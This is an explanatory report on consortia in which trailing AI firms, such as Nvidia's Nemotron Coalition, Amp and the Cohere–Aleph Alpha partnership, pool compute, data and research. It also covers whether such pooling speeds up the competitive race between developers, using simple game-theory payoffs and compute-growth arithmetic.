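# Catch-up consortia among second-tier AI firms and their effect on racing

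## What is a catch-up consortium, and what counts as racing?

A catch-up consortium is an agreement among separate artificial intelligence (AI) firms that trail the leading developers. Its members share models, data, computing power or research to narrow the gap. These firms build general-purpose AI models, which learn from large collections of text, images and code and can then write, program, answer questions or work through long tasks for a user. In late 2025, training one of the best of these models could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a new entrant also needed data and a tolerance for long losses, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

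Firms can pool their resources to cover the expense. In March, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI firms (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia's Kari Briski explained that such models are "a major investment most organizations can't make alone" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The effect of pooling on safety is less clear. AI firms already compete to release better models first, which can leave less time and money for making the models safe. A consortium might add another strong competitor, or it might bring several competitors under one set of rules.

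### What belongs in the category

A leader is a developer whose best models are at or very near the highest capability reached so far. A second-tier firm also builds general-purpose models but trails the leaders in capability, computing power ("compute") or both. Economists who model races call such a firm a follower. An agreement among second-tier firms counts as a catch-up consortium only if the members remain separate companies and share something used to build models. Several similar arrangements fail one of these tests.

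Firms in a consortium stay separate, while a merger combines them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the industry, records that SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI. After such a purchase, one owner decides how fast to build and how much to test, so there is no agreement between firms to keep or break. For a startup short of resources, the obvious alternative to pooling with other firms is a sale to a much larger company.

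A plain compute contract leaves both firms separate but need not involve joint work or shared research. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), even though all three build competing models.

Standards bodies coordinate how carefully their members work, but each member builds its own systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry organisation that inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. Government projects pool resources like catch-up consortia, but they use public facilities and serve public ends. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss group that trained a national model on public supercomputers. It is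 called a consortium but falls outside the definition because it is not a group of trailing firms trying to catch their competitors.

Real arrangements can fit more than one of these categories. A compute lease becomes a consortium once the two parties start training a model together. A consortium that writes safety rules for its members is also partly a standards body, and much of the case for consortia depends on that overlap.

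### Who leads, and how far behind the others are

In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Models from these two companies held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, at 46.

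Google is closer to Moonshot than to Anthropic on those numbers, so its place among the three leaders is the least secure. It does better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Gemini 4 Argon 166 on that index, against 169 for the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic then raised the top score to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

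The capability gap is how far a follower trails the leader, and it is easiest to grasp in units of time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For each model, Raschka looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Strong second-tier firms, then, trail by roughly three to six months.

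By this measure, a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, whether or not the leaders have advanced. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it reached 93 days only because 29 more days passed. Raschka's figures also leave out second-tier firms that keep their models closed. The leaders may have reached the same scores in private well before they released anything, in which case the true gap is wider.

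The gap also depends on the skill. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. But on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first, ahead of every model from the leaders.

Ranking developers by compute gives a somewhat different order. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five large developers were each using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Its central estimates were about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and Meta may have had more compute than Anthropic. Yet Meta had no model among the top six on the October index, so a shortage of chips cannot be the only reason firms fall behind.

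### Speed, and safety work given up for speed

Askell and colleagues define a technological race as a competition to develop a technology, where the largest reward goes to whoever gets there first. A firm in such a competition is racing if it develops the technology faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose to if its rivals held back too.

The comparison with what the firm would otherwise choose is essential because rapid progress alone does not prove that anyone is racing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores on the Epoch index have climbed faster since late 2024, when developers began building models that reason at length before answering. A firm with no competitors might have adopted that technique just as eagerly.

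One half of the definition can also be met without the other. Suppose a firm spends eight months training a model and two months testing it for dangerous behaviour. If it acquires more chips and finishes training in four months, it can release the model four months sooner without cutting any tests. If it keeps to eight months of training and cuts testing to two weeks, it gains only about six weeks, all by doing less safety testing. A consortium could plausibly speed up training with pooled chips while also making thorough tests cheaper for each member.

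Fast development can be dangerous even when no firm skips a safety test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the most capable system gets further ahead of that knowledge. The opposite of racing is therefore pacing, or holding development to a speed that safety work can match.

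The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the same report, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run.

### Why firms that would rather be careful may hurry

A table shows how two firms can end up racing when neither wants to. Each firm chooses to be careful or to hurry. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's. The numbers are invented, but Askell and colleagues use the same structure.

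| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying, since it reaches the market first. If B hurries, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. So A earns more by hurrying whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and each earns 1.

That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms would do better if both were careful, because each would then earn 3. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

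However much A trusts B to be careful, A does better on average by hurrying. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful then earns A an average of 3*p*, while hurrying earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is 1 more whatever the value of *p*.

Now suppose customers can tell a careful product from a rushed one and leave a firm that hurries while its rival is careful, so that hurrying alone earns 2 instead of 4. The average from hurrying becomes 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, and being careful is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds one half. Both firms being careful is now an equilibrium, and so is both hurrying. Which one they reach depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's much richer model, racing and pacing can also both be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

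Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a quantity in this example: a higher *p*, a larger payoff when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a firm that hurries alone, and a worse result when both hurry.

The table leaves out a lot. Firms choose how careful to be, and they interact repeatedly, so each can reward others' restraint or retaliate against their haste. Askell and colleagues therefore think a single-round game makes cooperation look harder than it is.

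The idea that both firms do better when both are careful is also an assumption. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game, originally from Domingos and Han, in which two companies earn 1.0 each in a round where both play safe and 2.0 each where both play unsafe. A company that plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 2.4 and leaves the rival with 0.6. Both companies therefore earn more per round when both play unsafe than when both play safe, but each unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of a later setback. Whether they would have done better by playing safe depends on how large that risk is, which real developers disagree about.

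### Two opposed answers

On one view, a catch-up consortium makes everyone hurry because it narrows the leader's head start. A leader that is two years ahead will probably stay in front even if it is careful and the follower hurries. Being careful might therefore give it a payoff of 3 whatever the follower does, compared with 2 if it hurries and takes a needless risk. If the head start shrinks to two months, a careful leader can lose. Its payoff from being careful against a hurrying rival falls towards 0, its payoff from hurrying alone rises towards 4, and it again faces the payoffs in the original table. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that cooperation is harder between close frontrunners, since each has more to gain by abandoning it and more reason to suspect that the other will.

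*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is some experimental support for the idea that followers race recklessly, though it may also mean that a follower who catches up by sharing chips and data would feel less need to take such risks.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) raises a worry that applies more directly to pooling. In its model, firms become more likely to release a product too early as their technologies grow more alike, and consortium members that build on one shared model would have very similar technologies.

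The opposite view is that when several firms pool their work, fewer separate projects compete, and the firms involved already have a forum in which to agree on rules. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives this view some formal support. In its model, spreading a fixed stock of resources over more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed, and consolidation can help under some conditions. OpenAI accepted a version of the argument in 2018, when it pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI before it did.

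The forum a consortium provides might matter as much as the number of firms competing. Members who see one another's training plans and test results have better grounds for trust, which would raise *p* in the calculation above. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company through which they would police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. That proposal concerns developers in general, but a catch-up consortium by definition leaves out the leaders, so its rules would not bind the firms with the most capable models.

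Pooling also doesn't always reduce the number of serious contenders. If six second-tier firms form a consortium to compete with three leaders, there are four contenders. That is down from nine if all six would otherwise have tried to reach the frontier on their own, but up from three if none of them could have come near it alone.

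## Which AI firms are pooling resources now, and what do they share?

Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training and running AI models, also builds its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. On 16 March 2026, it launched the Nemotron Coalition to help build the next generation, Nemotron 4. The coalition is the clearest current case of trailing AI firms working on a shared model, although Nvidia has kept most of the control and the members have promised very little.

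### Who belongs to the Nemotron Coalition

Four of the eight founding members, Mistral AI, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab, develop language models, so they are second-tier firms in the full sense. Black Forest Labs specialises in images and video. Perplexity runs an AI search service, Cursor makes a tool for programmers, and LangChain makes software for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using other programs. A company like LangChain can clearly use a good open model, but it isn't trying to overtake OpenAI.

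Four more firms had joined by early June. Nvidia lists them as H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. H Company, a French startup, builds agents that operate a computer through its screen and menus. Its chief executive, Gautier Cloix, says in the company's *Nemotron Coalition* (2026) that French and European companies need a place in the international groups that are building AI. The statement does not specify what H Company will contribute.

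In December Nvidia added cybersecurity partners. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the newcomers are ReversingLabs and Veracode, and the partners also include the data company Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike. With each round of entrants, the coalition has come to look more like a network of Nvidia's suppliers and customers than a group of model builders.

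### What each member contributes

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, they train the base model on worked examples and graded tasks until it follows instructions and does useful work.

Under the plan Nvidia announced in March, only Mistral and Nvidia build the base model, which they train on Nvidia's computing service, DGX Cloud. The other members help with post-training and testing. Cursor offers test data and performance requirements drawn from real programming work. LangChain offers its experience with agents, including the software that lets a model call tools and keep track of a long task. Black Forest Labs offers expertise in images, Sarvam offers its work on voice and underserved languages, and Thinking Machines Lab is to collaborate on data. Perplexity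 and Reflection AI have vaguer roles, offering general expertise in building models.

When Prime Intellect joined in June, it made a much more specific offer of more than 2,500 environments for reinforcement learning, along with the software to run them (Prime Intellect, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. An environment is a task packaged with its scoring program. The ones Prime Intellect offered cover software engineering, web browsing, mathematics and cybersecurity, among other fields.

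Prime Intellect thinks the hard part of building a competitive open model is now turning a capable base model into an agent that reliably finishes its work, rather than pretraining. If that is right, the smaller members could matter more than their limited involvement with the base model suggests. But Prime Intellect sells a post-training service, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

Prime Intellect's environments are also open to everyone, under licences that allow commercial use, so a leading lab could train on them too. The coalition gives Prime Intellect a reason to build more environments and fit them to Nemotron, but it doesn't give members training material that the leaders can't get.

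### What members keep for themselves

According to Nvidia's launch announcement, members "may contribute" data, tests, research or staff while continuing to develop their own models and products. The announcement includes no minimum contribution or penalty for contributing nothing.

NAVER Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, has been unusually open about what it shares. It trains its own model, HyperCLOVA X, from scratch on its own data and keeps ownership and control of it. NAVER Cloud (2026) explained that it gives the open ecosystem only source code used to build Nemotron. Its engineers also send Nvidia suggestions for improving the model's design as they train. In return, NAVER Cloud is using what it learns from the joint research to improve HyperCLOVA X in Korean, coding, mathematics and reasoning.

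NAVER Cloud both shares and receives know-how, but keeps its data and finished model to itself. That may be a sensible bargain for a firm whose customers want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and run under its own control, since such a firm can't easily give up its own model for a shared one. NAVER Cloud says it joined because a strong model now requires vast data, a stable training system, rigorous testing and knowledge of particular fields all at once, which is increasingly hard for any company to assemble alone.

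The coalition does not reduce the number of separate AI projects. NAVER Cloud still trains HyperCLOVA X, Mistral still builds its own models, and Nemotron 4 is an additional project. The argument that pooling calms a race by leaving fewer contenders therefore barely applies here. The coalition could still help as a forum, but its launch announcement does not require members to disclose training plans or test results for the models they build separately, which are the ones they compete on.

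### Who controls and owns Nemotron

Nvidia appears to make the important decisions. It runs the cloud where training takes place, names the products and announces their dates. The launch announcement describes no board or voting rule. A legal notice at the end reserves the release and timing of products to Nvidia's "sole discretion". Such wording is routine and proves little by itself, but it fits everything else Nvidia has published about the coalition.

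Nvidia plans to release the finished model openly, so ownership matters less than in an ordinary joint venture. For the current generation, Nemotron 3, Nvidia publishes the weights, training data, training recipe and tests. If it does the same for Nemotron 4, companies that contributed nothing will be able to download the model just as members can.

Contributing lets a member influence what the model is good at. If Cursor supplies tests based on real programming, Nvidia can tune the model towards the work that Cursor's customers do, and Cursor gets a better free model for its product. Members also learn from Nvidia's engineers, as NAVER Cloud does, and gain publicity. These benefits are probably too small to persuade a firm to hand over its most valuable data.

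### Why a chip supplier pays for other firms to catch up

No member has announced that it is paying for the shared training, and Nvidia seems to be paying for most of it. Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's generative AI software, told Reuters that the company was investing in Nemotron because every company and country needs open models it can rely on (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026).

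Nvidia also has a simpler commercial reason to support free models. Chips and models are complements, so when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that downloads a free model needs chips to run it, and more chips if it trains the model further on its own data. If most businesses instead rented access to a leader's model, Nvidia would depend more on a few very large buyers, including Google, which designs its own chips.

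*Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) also ties the December announcements to the chip market. The United States had closed routes for smuggling chips to China, chip rental prices in Asian data centres had then fallen, and Nvidia wanted customers to run models on their own machines.

Nvidia, the coalition's sponsor, also sells chips to leading labs. It earns money both when followers train more to catch up and when leaders train more to stay ahead. So whatever the members want, Nvidia has little commercial reason to favour a slowdown.

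### What the coalition has produced so far

The coalition has not yet released its first model. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first in the new series, would come out in early 2027, about a year after the coalition began. Nvidia plans to follow it with a larger model, Ultra, for harder tasks and a cheaper one, Lightning, for routine work.

Nvidia had set no public deadline for Nemotron 4. In August, employees working on the project told the news site The Information that it might be ready as early as late autumn, but Nvidia did not confirm their account. The employees also expected the largest version to have at least one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Final training was not complete at that point.

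Nvidia presented a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in Taipei in June and named coalition partners on stage. The model has 550 billion parameters but uses only about 55 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run. Nemotron 3 belongs to the generation before the coalition's joint project, so it is weak evidence of what pooling resources can achieve.

Nvidia mainly promotes Nemotron 4 Super as efficient, saying it will generate text up to five times faster, with "frontier accuracy" on coding and office work. Faster generation makes a model cheaper to use, which could win customers from the leaders without narrowing the gap in capability. According to The Information, Nvidia's goal is to challenge the best open models. Even the best of those, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed models in Raschka's comparison.

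The members' contribution is also hard to judge. The summary of the December announcement lists "data, expertise and domain intelligence" from the coalition but gives no breakdown by firm, and it doesn't mention the base model that Mistral was to develop with Nvidia. Even if Nemotron 4 turns out to be excellent, Nvidia might have built something nearly as good alone. Testing the effect of pooling fairly would require comparing versions trained with and without the members' contributions.

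Nvidia has since formed a similar group, the Cosmos Coalition, with Black Forest Labs, the video company Runway and several robotics firms to develop models of the physical world. These models are useful for training robots, but the group is not competing with the leaders to build the most capable general-purpose model.

### Amp and the shared purchase of compute

Amp, a startup in Menlo Park, California, began by pooling buying power. Its founder, Anjney Midha, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares it to an electricity grid. According to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’*, Amp uses investors' money to buy computing power from data-centre operators. AI startups draw on this shared supply and contribute further funds or other resources in return.

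Amp's members gain bargaining power. Liam Fedus, who runs Periodic Labs, a member that builds AI for scientific discovery, regards collective bargaining as the main value of the arrangement. His company would struggle to get enough compute by itself. Data-centre operators have more reason to negotiate with Amp than with a single startup, because Amp can combine many startups' orders.

Sharing can also reduce the number of idle chips. A startup may rent enough chips for its largest training run and then leave many unused between runs. Amp estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of computing capacity inside independent AI labs sits idle, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, though Amp has an interest in a high estimate. Suppose several labs have 1,000 chips in total and 350 are idle at any time. If better scheduling cut the idle number to 100, an invented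 figure, the labs would have 900 chips working instead of 650, or 38 per cent more computing from the same hardware. The gain would be smaller if the labs all wanted to train at the same time.

The sums are large for a company founded in January 2026. The Star reported that Amp had raised more than $1.3 billion. Amp's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026), a fact sheet from May, describes the $1.3 billion as "committed", which may mean that investors have promised some of the money but not yet paid it. Amp expected to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and was aiming for 1,900 megawatts within five years. The industry often measures data centres by the electrical power they can use. Midha told Sources that thousands of chips were already running through Amp and that several hundred megawatts would arrive by the end of the year, a less precise figure than the fact sheet's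 200.

Amp's founding members are Periodic Labs, Black Forest Labs, Eleven Labs, Mistral, Arena and Sesame. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also belong to the Nemotron Coalition. Mistral is the only founding member that clearly competes to build general-purpose language models. Eleven Labs, for example, makes synthetic voices and could use a lot of compute without putting any pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI.

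Some Amp startups may also share training data or models with other members, or train models together, but these plans are tentative. Doing so would make Amp a research consortium. For now, it is closer to a buying group whose members do their own research. Cheaper compute lets all of them move faster but gives them no joint say over how carefully they work.

Midha's company, Amp, also has a venture capital arm that invests in firms the grid supplies. The grid provides compute to these portfolio companies at cost, then resells the excess at a modest profit. Amp is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which in Amp's case is to "maximize the world's frontier output". The fact sheet lists no safety conditions for firms that use the compute.

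### When a partnership starts to become a merger

In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha announced a deal that is harder to classify. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, calls it a strategic partnership. Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were spending billions on staff, chips and data centres. By combining with Aleph Alpha, it could hope to offer governments and businesses a stronger alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

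The deal appears to create a small consortium, but one investor would probably own part of both companies. Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round. Investors in such a round normally receive shares.

An owner with a stake in two competitors gains little when one takes business from the other, so it has reason to encourage them to share research, divide the work and eventually stop training duplicate models. The more they do so, the less it matters that they are separate companies. A deal that gave one company ownership of both would be a merger.

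Whether Cohere and Aleph Alpha merge may affect racing more than how much they share. A merger could leave one project where there had been two, whereas the Nemotron Coalition's members have shown no sign of combining theirs. The merged firm might still put more pressure on the leaders than either could alone. But Goldman thinks that countries outside the United States and China mainly want to avoid being left out of AI and do not expect to win the race. A firm that serves those countries can succeed with a model that is good enough and locally controlled, even if the gap with the leaders stays the same.

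### National ambitions and looser alliances

Firms from several countries have joined pools led by Nvidia, an American company, because they want local control. They include Mistral and H Company from France, Sarvam from India and NAVER Cloud from South Korea. The Star reported that Nvidia and Mistral also announced a plan in 2026 to pool computing power for European companies and governments, hoping to make them less dependent on American technology giants. Because Nvidia is one of those giants, the plan might replace reliance on American AI services with reliance on American chips.

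South Korea is also backing a large national programme, which Goldman describes as state-led. A government that funds several developers can require them to share results or make them compete for support, so public money alone does not create a consortium.

Other groups are still looking for participants. The AI Alliance, a membership association, is seeking model builders and compute suppliers for Project Tapestry. Interested firms sign a letter of intent, which is usually not binding.

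### Announcements compared with results

The table compares the three main arrangements for pooling resources. It may omit similar agreements elsewhere, especially in East Asia.

| | Nemotron Coalition | Amp | Cohere and Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What firms share** | Data, tests, training tools and expertise for a common model | Buying power and compute; possibly data and models later | Resources and access to each other's markets |
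| **Who pays** | Mostly Nvidia, it appears | Investors and member startups | Schwarz Group is to provide $600 million |
| **Who decides** | Nvidia controls training and release | Amp negotiates and buys; startups direct their own research | The two companies, with growing influence for Schwarz Group |
| **Who owns the result** | Anyone can use the open model; members own their separate models | Each startup, unless it chooses to share | The partners, or a single company if they merge |
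| **What they announced** | Nemotron 4, starting with Super in early 2027 | 200 megawatts by the end of 2026 and 1.9 gigawatts within five years | A strategic partnership and a new funding round for Cohere |
| **What they have delivered** | No Nemotron 4 model by early December 2026; Prime Intellect's training environments are public | Thousands of chips in use, according to Midha | A financing commitment, as of April 2026 |

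## How much of the gap can pooling close?

The consortia formed in 2026 have released too little for anyone to measure how much they help their members. A calculation suggests that five small AI developers might gain about a year by pooling their compute. Economists who estimated how older consortia changed their members' research found much smaller effects.

### Pooled compute, measured in years

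Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year, and let *s* be a follower's compute as a share of the leader's. At some point in the past, the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If that was *T* years ago, the leader's compute has since grown by *g* to the power *T*, which must equal 1/*s*. Taking logarithms gives the follower's lag:

*T* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

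When *n* equal firms pool all their compute, their share rises from *s* to *ns*, and the lag falls by ln(*n*)/ln(*g*) years.

Suppose five firms each have 5 per cent of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute quadruples every year. Each firm alone is about 2.2 years behind (ln(20)/ln(4)). If they pool their compute, they have 25 per cent of the leader's and are one year behind.

Some of the pooled compute would probably be wasted, because the chips may differ and sit in different countries, and moving data between distant sites takes time. If half is wasted, the pool has the equivalent of 12.5 per cent of the leader's compute and trails by 1.5 years. Pooling then saves each firm about eight months instead of fourteen.

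Each extra member helps less than the one before. When *g* is 4, the pool has to double its membership to save another half a year, and it would need 20 such firms and no waste to match the leader.

The gain also comes only once. A pool that quadruples its compute every year stays one year behind. If it only triples it, the lag grows by about two and a half months a year and returns to 2.2 years after five to six years. If it only doubles it, the gain is gone in a little over two years.

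### How fast the leaders' compute is growing

An annual growth factor of four fits the best available estimates. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that it rose roughly 17-fold over the two years, or a little over fourfold a year.

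The pace seems to have held in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. AI chips have also become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so tripled spending could buy nearly four times the compute and quadrupled spending about five times. With *g* at 5, the five firms in the example would be 1.9 years behind alone and 0.9 years behind together, so pooling would save them about a year, slightly less than in the original example.

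The world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A consortium that only grew as fast as the industry would therefore fall further behind. It would also have to bid against the leaders for chips, and the hourly price of renting them rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. xAI, a second-tier firm, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. It apparently judged that renting those chips to a leader was worth more than using them to catch up.

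The leaders can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. Their growth would then have to slow towards that of total chip production, and a consortium could keep pace more easily, provided it had secured its chips before the leaders took most of the supply.

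### Could mid-sized economies pool enough?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a much larger pool, made up of mid-sized economies, could assemble enough compute to produce frontier models in the next few years. The partnership they propose would be a government project and so not a catch-up consortium, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same.

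By their own count, the G7 countries other than the United States have 79,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States has 1,079,000. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone is higher than that US total, so the count must leave out many chips. The proportions may still be about right. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, and at the same ratio the rest of the G7 would have about 5.5 per cent.

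Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. So if the rest of the G7 pooled all its AI chips, it would have between a third and just over half of OpenAI's compute, and with *g* at 4 it would trail by five to nine months. But universities, businesses and cloud customers already use those chips. A partnership that obtained a tenth of them would trail by more than two years.

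New data centres would help close the gap. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Assuming each chip does the work of three H100s, the five sites would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had slightly more than that at the end of 2025, so the European sites would open about two years behind OpenAI.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. They expect the leading computing cluster to cost about $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing in all, roughly the cost of one leading cluster in 2028. They don't think the partnership has to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral built models close to the frontier for less. The claim that pooled compute would suffice therefore depends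 heavily on better methods. Pooled compute could plausibly be enough to produce one strong model, but it is much less likely to be enough to stay level with the leaders year after year.

### Why more compute may not mean a better model

A firm with far less compute than the leader can still be close to it in capability. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese developers probably have far less to spend on chips. The formula would put a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute 1.7 years behind, but Raschka found that Moonshot trails by only about three months. Followers can copy approaches that the leaders have already shown to work, without repeating many of the failures. Meta, by contrast, has plenty of chips but no model near the top.

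The gap also depends on how firms use their chips. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to run models for customers. A consortium with few customers could devote nearly all its chips to research and training. The pool in the example, with 25 per cent of the leader's total compute, would then have half as much research compute as the leader and would trail by six months instead of a year.

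In 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A consortium that shares one large training run but leaves each member to do its own experiments may therefore be pooling the smaller part of the cost.

Better software and chip design also increase how much a given amount of compute can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A pool with old chips or inefficient software could fall behind even if its share of the world's compute stayed constant.

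### What adds up when firms share it

A chip that is training the consortium's model can't train a member's own model at the same time. Data is easier to share, since a firm that gives away a copy still has the original. Suppose five developers have each paid experts to write 20,000 graded programming problems, with no overlap. If they share all of them, each ends up with 100,000 problems for the price of 20,000. Evaluations can be shared like data, because every member can run the same test of whether a model finishes its tasks or helps with a cyberattack.

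Abecassis and colleagues point out that most of the text developers train on is already public. Pooling saves mainly on cleaning data and paying experts to label it, which is expensive work that companies usually keep private.

Training is a fixed cost, which makes it well suited to sharing. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares it to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it. Running the model is more like printing copies, since the cost rises with the number of users. Ten firms can split the cost of training one model, but each must still pay to run it for its own customers.

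People are much harder to pool. A leading researcher who moves to the consortium stops working for the member that sent them, so members have good reason to send someone else. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled despite its abundant chips and data partly because it had too few leading researchers. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta set out to fix this in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. A consortium would have to compete with this kind of recruiting.

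A consortium can combine its members' secret methods only if they reveal them, and firms least want competitors to learn the most valuable ones. Sharing a method also adds nothing where two members have already found it independently. Focus may get worse as a group grows. Five firms that want a coding model, a voice model, a small model for phones and two different kinds of research assistant may settle on something that suits none of them very well.

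### A tenth or a fiftieth of the cost

Nathan Lambert shares that worry about focus but thinks companies will form a consortium anyway. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that joint funding is the only stable way to pay for open models near the frontier in the long run. Training costs are moving from millions of dollars to billions, and a company that gives away its best model loses potential revenue from selling access. He expects Chinese startups such as Moonshot to feel this pressure first. Nvidia can pay for open models for now, but it might stop if they compete too well with its largest customers, its chip business weakens, or it decides to keep the best model for itself.

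More businesses will come to depend on open models. Lambert thinks many of them would pay a tenth of the cost of training a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion, so a tenth would be $280 million and a fiftieth $56 million, before the cost of experiments and staff. In return, members would have some say over matters such as the model's size, or get the model early enough to build tools for it.

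Lambert's instinct is that such a project would fail, because he thinks good training takes intense concentration and close integration of every part of the work, by people pursuing their own vision instead of trying to please every possible user. He expects economic pressure to outweigh this eventually. But adding members lowers each member's cost and also makes it harder to stay focused. A member pays a fiftieth of the cost only if there are about fifty members, and it then has to persuade the others to build the model it wants.

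He may also be too confident that companies will pay. Suppose each dollar spent on a shared model is worth 10 cents to each of 50 members. The group gains $5 from that dollar, but the member that spent it gets back only 10 cents. Each member would therefore prefer to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. The temptation is greater with an open model, because a company can use it without joining.

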